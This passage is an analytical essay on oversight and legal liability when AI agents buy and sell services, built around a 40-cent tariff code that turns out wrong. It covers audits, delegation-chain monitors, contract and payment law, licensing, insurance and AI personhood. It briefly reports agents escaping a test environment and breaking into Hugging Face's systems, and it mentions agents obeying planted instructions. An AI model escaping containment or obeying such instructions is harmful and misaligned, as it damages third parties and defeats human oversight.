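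Some random checks have to remain. An expert that knew the auditor looked only at expensive shipments could be careless with the others. The carrier also has to correct for the uneven sample when it estimates an expert's overall error rate, because each ordinary code sampled in the example represents about 35 others, while each expensive one represents only itself.

### Refunds and suspension

Some refunds need no human judgement, because software can tell when an expert never answered or returned a code that does not exist. A marketplace could guarantee refunds in such cases, or experts could promise them. Refunds are most useful as a warning, since a rise across many buyers may be the first sign that an expert's answers have become less reliable.

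If an audit finds a problem, the importer can remove the expert from its approved list, and a marketplace can stop listing it for everyone. One mistake doesn't justify either step, because an expert that is right 96% of the time will make about 12 mistakes in a sample of 299. The number of mistakes that triggers removal or delisting should be one that careful experts rarely reach, as when a marketplace tests new sellers.

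Suspending the expert does not correct the codes it has already sold, and its owner may return under a new name. The importer should therefore search its log for every declaration that relied on the expert and correct the false ones before customs finds them. Few buyers could do this with only a record of payments.

### Oversight along a delegation chain

The importer may never deal directly with some of the agents that handle its question. Its agent might hire a classifier, which hires a materials expert. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) propose a framework for passing authority and responsibility along such a chain. All three work at Google DeepMind and helped develop the idea of the sandbox economy.

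They want the amount of oversight to depend on the task, and two of its properties matter most for the tariff code. One is *verifiability*, or how easily someone can check the result. If a result is too hard to check, the agent should keep dividing the task until an available test can check each part. This works for much software but less well for the filament's tariff code, because one part of the question will still require a judgement about which rule applies, however finely the agent divides it.

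*Reversibility* is how far someone can undo the effects of an action. It suggests a practical solution for the importer. A purchased code does no harm until it appears in a declaration, so the agent could buy codes without interruption, and an employee could approve the declarations in batches, with the expensive and unusual ones at the top. The employee would then make fewer, larger decisions, as users do when they approve plans in Claude Code.

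*Span of control* is a management term for the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively. Tomašev and colleagues argue that people who supervise agents need a similar limit, set to keep fatigue low and mistakes rare, but they give no number. The false-alarm rate matters at least as much as the number of agents. By the earlier figures, one reviewer with six hours a day for escalations could handle the false alarms from 10,000 trades at a rate of 0.4%, but the carrier would need about 12 reviewers at a rate of 8.5%.

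A *liability firebreak* is a point in the chain where an agent must either accept full responsibility for everything that happens further down or stop and ask the human principal for new authority. Before hiring the materials expert, the classifier would have to guarantee the final code or ask the importer for permission. Even if the guarantee is legally binding, it is worth little if the classifier's owner cannot pay. Stopping to ask would cost more than the code if it happened often. For 40-cent purchases, firebreaks seem most useful if a funded company backs the first expert and the importer deals only with that company.

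*Attestation* replaces direct supervision of distant agents with signed reports. The classifier checks the materials expert's work and signs a statement about it. The importer's agent checks the classifier's work and that statement. It never inspects the materials expert, so it has to trust the classifier's ability to check others, which a third party could certify. Longer chains can be less trustworthy. If each report is reliable 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all five reports in a chain will be reliable only 77% of the time.

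The framework also narrows an agent's authority at each step. The classifier might let the materials expert see the filament's composition and spend ten cents, but not see the importer's name or other shipments. If a monitor detects suspicious behaviour, the system should cancel permissions along the whole chain at once.

Spending limits, logs and AI monitors exist as products, and Anthropic has tested its monitor on programming work. The monitor also checks tasks that one agent hands to another, but Anthropic reports no separate test of those checks. Tomašev and colleagues report no experiments, and there is no comparable evidence yet that liability firebreaks, signed reports along a chain or the repeated division of tasks would work in an open market of experts. The payment standards do not fully support these measures either. Tomašev and colleagues note that AP2 cannot hold a payment until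 someone has verified the work, and has no built-in way to recover a payment once made.

Cost may be the larger obstacle. The paper accepts that negotiating, contracting and verifying can cost more than a short, routine, low-stakes task is worth, so agents should bypass the full framework for such tasks. A 40-cent tariff code for ordinary filament nearly fits that description. The importer could afford the full procedure for a $50,000 shipment and would rely on limits and samples for the rest.

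The paper also warns against a *moral crumple zone*, in which a person has no real control over the outcome and is there mainly to take the blame. An employee who had to approve 10,000 codes in an eight-hour day would have less than three seconds for each.

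## Who is legally responsible for a bad trade

Suppose the importer's agent finds a tariff expert through a marketplace and pays it 40 cents for the filament's tariff code. The expert pays a data seller 5 cents for the relevant customs notes. The data leave out the note that gives form priority over material, so the expert returns 3907.70 when the right heading is 3916. The importer uses the code for 20 shipments, underpaying the duty by $600 on each, before customs finds the mistake.

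Under US customs law, the fine for a negligent error of this kind can reach twice the unpaid duty, so up to $24,000 here. The importer must also pay the missing $12,000, but it would have owed that with the right code, so its loss is the fine and the cost of dealing with it.

Customs will pursue the importer, because US law requires importers to take reasonable care over the declaration. The importer can't pass that responsibility to a program. The importer can argue that it was careful, and records showing that it tested the experts and audited samples would help. If it finds the error in its own log and reports it before it knows of a customs investigation, the penalty for negligence normally falls to the interest on the unpaid duty. That reduction would save the importer far more than it could recover through most lawsuits.

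### Contracts between programs

The importer can sue the expert for breach of contract only if the two have a contract. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which allows two programs to form a contract even if no person knew what the programs did or reviewed the terms.

UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations' trade law commission, goes further in its *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, which it adopted in 2024. A model law is a template that binds nobody until a country enacts it. Four of its rules matter for the tariff code:

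- A contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed it.
- An automated action belongs to whoever uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed another way to decide. An unexpected result does not change this.
- A party can't rely on the other side's automated action if the other side could not reasonably have expected it and the first party knew, or should have known, that.
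- Nobody escapes a legal duty merely by using an automated system.

If a misplaced decimal point made the importer's agent offer $4,000 for the code, the third rule would probably stop the expert from holding the importer to that price. The rule would not let the expert avoid responsibility for a wrong code, because the importer had no reason to know it was wrong.

These rules leave some doubt about agents that misread their instructions. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning to investors, in its share offering filing, that it is unclear when an agent's actions bind its user or the company deploying it. A signed mandate reduces this doubt because the expert can point to the limits that the importer's employee approved.

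The contract may still be worth very little to the importer. If two programs can agree to terms that nobody read, the importer's agent can accept a clause that limits the expert's liability to the price paid. Courts may refuse to enforce some of these clauses, but the law protects businesses from them less than it protects consumers. Without a written promise of accuracy, a seller of advice usually owes reasonable care, not a correct answer.

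Standard terms could save agents from negotiating liability for every 40-cent sale. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a draft of such terms for the European Law Institute, which has not yet approved them. A marketplace could require all its sellers to use the same terms, including fixed compensation for a wrong code.

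### Unauthorised payments

Payment law protects people whose money leaves an account without their permission. In the US, a consumer who quickly reports a lost or stolen debit card loses at most $50. In the EU, the payment company must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, and the customer loses at most €50 unless they committed fraud or were grossly negligent.

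The importer is a business, so the US consumer rule does not cover it. EU law lets payment companies agree on weaker protection with business customers. If the importer holds the key to its own stablecoin wallet, there may be no payment company to ask for a refund.

It is also unclear whether an agent that exceeds its instructions has made an unauthorised payment, because its owner gave it access to the money. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a US law firm, concludes that existing payment rules offer only partial analogies for agents that misunderstand an order or obey a planted instruction. In the tariff case, the importer authorised the purchase. Even if it had not, it would recover only 40 cents under these rules and would still have to pay the $24,000 fine.

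### The agent's maker and the marketplace

The importer could argue that the supplier of its buyer agent should have made the agent check the chapter notes. But the importer chose the agent, set its limits and decided to reuse the code 20 times. The supplier's terms probably also limit its liability. However, according to *Law at the Speed of AI*, Anthropic accepts in its filing that it may face claims even where a customer configured or supervised the agent.

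The importer has an even weaker case against the developer of the underlying model, because the model worked from incomplete data that someone else supplied. The case would be stronger if a fault in the model had caused the error, but the importer would need technical evidence that only the developer holds.

A claim against the marketplace depends on what the marketplace promised. If it falsely advertised that it tested every expert, the importer could sue for misrepresentation. A US marketplace that only listed the expert could invoke Section 230, a 1996 law that protects online services from many claims over information that others provide, such as a tariff code from an independent expert. That defence would be weaker if the marketplace rewrote answers or sold them as its own.

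### The expert and the data seller

The expert that gave the wrong answer is the natural target of a legal claim. In many US states, a business that carelessly supplies false information to guide others' business decisions can be liable to people who reasonably relied on the information and lost money. English law has a similar rule for negligent misstatement.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible after its chatbot misinformed a passenger about discounted fares. It rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to pay about C$812. According to Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks such laws, California's AB 316 also prevents developers and users of AI from escaping a claim by blaming the AI's autonomy, though they can still argue that they took ordinary care or that the harm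 was unforeseeable.

The importer would have to prove more than the passenger did. A wrong code alone does not show carelessness, since even the careful expert in the earlier examples is wrong 4% of the time. The importer would need other evidence, for example that the expert had never tested its data. The expert could reply that no reasonable business would risk $24,000 on a 40-cent answer without checking it. Many US courts also reject negligence claims for purely financial losses that the parties could have dealt with in their contract.

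The data seller may be most at fault, but it has no contract with the importer and may not know that the importer exists. Courts usually limit liability for false information to the people the information was meant for. The expert has a contract with the data seller and could try to recover any compensation it pays the importer, though this may never happen if the expert goes bankrupt first.

### Whether a claim is worth bringing

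In the US, each side usually pays its own lawyers, even if it wins. Suppose a lawsuit would cost the importer $15,000, the importer has a 40% chance of winning, and there is a 50% chance that the expert can pay. The expected recovery on the $24,000 fine is $4,800, so suing would lose money on average. The loss would have to exceed $75,000 to justify the lawsuit, or $37,500 if the expert could certainly pay.

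All of this applies only if the importer knows whom to sue. If the importer has only the expert's payment address, it must first pay someone to trace the owner, who may live abroad.

Small losses are unlikely to reach a court individually. If an expert's wrong customs codes cost 10,000 importers $50 each, the total harm is $500,000, but none of them will hire a lawyer over $50. The importers could sue as a group, or a public authority could bring a case covering all the losses, if the importers' records show that one expert caused them. Contract clauses that require individual arbitration could block the group lawsuit.

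### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the directive counts software and AI systems as products. A producer is liable for a defect without proof of carelessness, even if the defect arose from what the system learned after its release. If a producer withholds technical evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court presumes the product was defective.

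An importer in the EU could not use the directive to recover a customs fine. Only natural persons can claim under it, mainly for death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. It does not cover a company's purely financial loss.

The result would be different if a health app bought a dose calculation from an expert agent and a patient was injured. The patient could sue the producer of the defective software without a contract between them, and no disclaimer between the agents would defeat the claim. The data seller's liability would be less certain, because the directive does not treat information itself as a product but can cover a digital service that a product needs to work, such as live traffic data in a navigation system.

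The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove carelessness involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025. The importer would therefore have to rely on contract and negligence law, which differ between EU countries.

US courts have started to treat some AI systems as products too. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which a court allowed a product liability claim against a chatbot developer to proceed. US product liability law usually excludes purely financial losses as well, so it gives the importer little help.

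### Licences to give advice

An expert agent can break the law even when its answer is right. Under US customs law, only licensed brokers may do "customs business" for others, which includes classifying goods. An importer can classify its own filament, but an expert agent that classifies it for a particular declaration may need a licence. Anyone who intentionally does customs business without a required licence risks a fine of up to $10,000 per transaction, for a code that sells for $0.40.

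Law, medicine and finance have similar restrictions, which often apply to advice on one person's circumstances but usually not to general information. This is awkward for expert agents, because buyer agents pay them to apply general rules to a principal's case. For example, explaining how courts read a type of clause is probably information, but saying whether a named tenant should sign a particular lease looks more like legal advice. Medical software may also need approval as a medical device.

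A licensed customs broker could run the expert agent itself. The importer would then deal with an identifiable business that has to supervise the work, keep records and protect its licence. The broker would still have to rely on checking samples of the agent's work, as a large buyer does.

Hadfield and Koh suggest that agents themselves may eventually need something like an occupational licence, with special training required before they work in areas such as law or finance. Such a licence would have to expire when the owner replaced the underlying model, because the licensed version would no longer be the one on sale.

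### Rules written for AI

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems mainly according to their use. Companies that sell systems for high-risk uses, such as deciding who gets a loan, have to manage risks, keep records and allow human oversight. Most of these duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027 for uses like lending. These duties don't apply in the importer's case, because classifying goods for a private company is not on the high-risk list.

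Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the act since August 2025, including giving technical information to companies that build on their models. A separate rule requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, but this has no effect when both parties are programs. The act has no separate category for agents and gives the importer no right to compensation.

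Singapore's voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, recommends that organisations limit an agent's powers before using it, make particular people accountable for it, test and monitor it, and tell users what they are responsible for. An importer that followed it would have better evidence of reasonable care, but the framework does not determine who pays for a wrong code.

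The US standards agency NIST started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. Part of its work concerns how an agent can prove its identity and show whose authority it acts under. Common standards could make it cheaper to trace the expert agent, but they would not make the agent's owner liable.

### Proposals in the US Congress

The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new AI safety rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that courts have few precedents for dividing responsibility between the company that develops a model and the company that uses it.

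Several members of Congress want to settle legal responsibility by statute. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) describes the draft SAFE AI Act as the strongest of three major proposals on advanced AI. The Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) covers a narrower draft, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. A bill by Senators Hawley and Murphy deals with hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026).

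The older AI LEAD Act would cover developers and *deployers*, the companies that put an AI system to use. The National Law Review explains that a deployer could ask the court to dismiss a claim against it if the developer is available and solvent. None of these proposals is law.

| Proposal | Who would be liable | For what | Would it help with the tariff fine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Model developers | Unintended actions against third parties | Doubtful, because the importer bought the answer and may not count as a third party |
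| CLAIM Act (draft) | Model developers | Harm that agents cause to third parties | Doubtful, for the same reason |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Developers and operators of agents | Hacking | No, unless the expert's agent broke into a system |
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and deployers that misuse or modify a system | Defective design, failure to warn, broken promises | Possibly, but the federal right to sue is for individuals and public attorneys |
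| AI AGENT Act | Providers of consumers' agents | Breach of duties of care and loyalty | No, because it concerns consumers' agents |

The emphasis on hacking reflects recent events. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Hugging Face was a third party because it never agreed to deal with those agents. An importer that pays for bad advice did agree to the deal, and the current proposals largely leave its claim to contract and negligence law.

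### Linking an agent to an answerable party

Most of the importer's possible claims fail if it cannot find the expert's owner. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes several tools that could help. *Identity binding* would link an agent's actions to a person or company. An *agent ID* would carry information about the agent, such as its developer and the incidents it has been involved in. *Certification* would let others verify claims about how the agent behaves. The paper also discusses ways to report incidents and undo an agent's actions.

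The numbers that the ERC-8004 registry gives to agents don't identify who is legally responsible for them, because anyone can register a blockchain address without revealing a name. One of Hadfield and Koh's suggestions is to require every agent that makes contracts to be registered to an identified person or organisation that is legally accountable for all its actions. They compare this to the rule that companies must register before they can sue or be sued in a state's courts.

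Hadfield and Koh also see a difficulty with accountability for *all* actions. The law seldom holds people liable for harm they could neither foresee nor control. Under ordinary agency law, a principal is responsible only for acts within the authority it gave, or appeared to give, its agent. If an owner tells an AI agent to "make money", it is hard to say which acts fall within that authority. New rules for AI agents may therefore have to hold owners responsible more often than existing law does.

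The Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) says the AI AGENT Act would create a federal register of trusted consumer agents, and NIST would identify technical standards. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, the AI LEAD Act would require foreign developers to name someone in the US who can receive legal papers. That would help the importer if the model's developer were foreign, but a foreign tariff expert that only used someone else's model might not have to name anyone.

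Registration also helps payment companies, which have to know who their customers are to prevent money laundering. Zhang and colleagues ask who the customer is when an agent controls a wallet, and warn that criminals could hide behind chains of agents. No jurisdiction licenses an AI agent as a financial institution, so a person or company has to hold any licence.

A $100 registration fee would cost the expert less than a tenth of a cent per code if it sold 125,000 a year. But the median paid seller in Coinbase's directory had earned only $3.96, so the fee would shut out most beginners. The law could exempt sellers below a certain income, as long as dishonest owners could not qualify by splitting their business into many small ones. The register could also protect honest sellers by keeping owners' names private until a court asks for them.

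### Insurance

Naming a responsible party is of little use if that party cannot pay. Suppose the expert promises to cover every wrong code that customs finds. With the earlier figures (125,000 codes a year, 4% of them wrong, and one wrong code in twenty noticed by customs), it would face 250 claims a year. If 249 of them cost $50 each and the other costs $24,000, the total is $36,450, or about 29 cents per code. The price would rise from 40 cents to about 69 cents, plus the insurer's costs and profit.

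This is expensive, but some importers would pay it. The expert could sell the code for 40 cents and offer only a refund, or charge more and offer compensation up to a fixed limit. Without a limit, a single $1 million claim in a year would add $8 to the cost of every code.

An insurer would also want to test the expert, compare its record with others and charge careless sellers more. That could reward quality better than public ratings, if the insurer learns whether the codes turned out to be right. But an insured seller loses less from its own carelessness, so the insurer would normally make the seller pay the first part of each claim. The insurer also has to prepare for hundreds of claims at once if many experts use the same faulty model.

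Xu compares insurance with making the agent's human sponsor fully liable and with having the agent put down a deposit. Xu recommends starting with sponsor liability and gradually relying more on insurance and deposits. Xu sees sponsor liability as having a drawback, because sponsors would keep tight control of their agents. The importer, however, would benefit from tighter control by the expert's owner.

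### Legal personhood for agents

Companies can own property, make contracts and be sued even though they are not people. Hadfield and Koh describe a second route to accountability, in which AI agents could do the same. The importer could sue the expert agent itself, and a court could seize the money in the agent's wallet.

Supporters of legal personhood for AI agents argue that it would provide a defendant when no person could have foreseen an agent's act or when nobody clearly controls the agent. It would also limit the owner's losses, as a company does for its shareholders, which could encourage useful but risky services. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2024) proposes giving advanced AI systems some rights to make contracts, own property and sue for a different reason, which is that they would then have more to gain from trading with people than from conflict with them.

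Opponents answer that the owner could use the agent to avoid liability. If the expert agent held $500, the importer could recover at most $500 of its $24,000, while the owner kept past profits. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant raised this danger in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017). A fine would deter the agent only if its goals made it avoid losing money, and a court could not imprison it. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider an "electronic person" status for the most autonomous robots. More than 150 experts opposed the idea in an open letter, and the EU has not adopted it. Utah and Idaho have passed laws against AI personhood.

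Whether or not the agent is a legal person, the importer would need the same protections: a register, a minimum amount of money or insurance, and a way to pursue an owner who drains the agent's wallet. Once those exist, the expert's owner could form an ordinary company instead. For a seller of tariff codes, personhood therefore seems to add little except another way to limit the owner's liability. The argument for personhood is stronger for agents that really have no owner, but refusing to register them could keep them out of the market.

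### Where to place the loss

A common principle in the economics of law is that whoever can prevent a loss most cheaply should bear it, as long as they can pay.

| Party | What it can prevent | Can it pay? | Risk of placing the whole loss there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importer, as deployer | Unchecked use of a code on valuable or repeated shipments | Usually, up to the value of its business | Sellers have little reason to be careful |
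| Expert's owner | Poor data, weak testing, false claims of accuracy | Often not without insurance | Small sellers close and reappear under new names |
| Data seller | Missing or outdated customs notes | Often not | It can't predict how buyers will use a 5-cent file |
| Marketplace | Untested or anonymous sellers | More often than a small expert | It admits only large, established sellers |
| Model developer | Faults that affect every expert using its model | Usually, if it is a large company | It pays for errors in data and instructions it never saw |

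For the tariff fine, the expert should pay for errors caused by careless work, then recover the money from the data seller if faulty data caused the error. The importer should bear part of the loss, because only it knew it was using one cheap answer for 20 shipments. If the expert can't be found or can't pay, there is a good case for charging the marketplace that admitted it, up to a limit. The marketplace could spread the cost of testing and insurance over many sales, and it can require a name and proof of insurance before listing an expert. This fallback would not cover an expert that the importer's agent found on the open web.

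Developer liability suits a fault that affects many experts at once, because one repair by the developer can prevent thousands of wrong codes. It suits the missing chapter note much less well. The Fulcrum describes a federal policy proposal that would protect developers when a third party misuses their tools, but the proposal's principle would not settle the tariff case, because neither side misused anything.

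Liability can also work alongside other methods. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) compares ordinary lawsuits with two alternatives. One gives companies immunity in return for audits and disclosure, and the other compensates victims regardless of fault. The audits and disclosure could help the importer choose an expert, but the importer would still bear the fine if that expert failed. A no-fault fund suits the many losses that are too small for a lawsuit. A marketplace that added one cent to each of a million sales would collect $10,000, enough to pay 200 importers $50 each.
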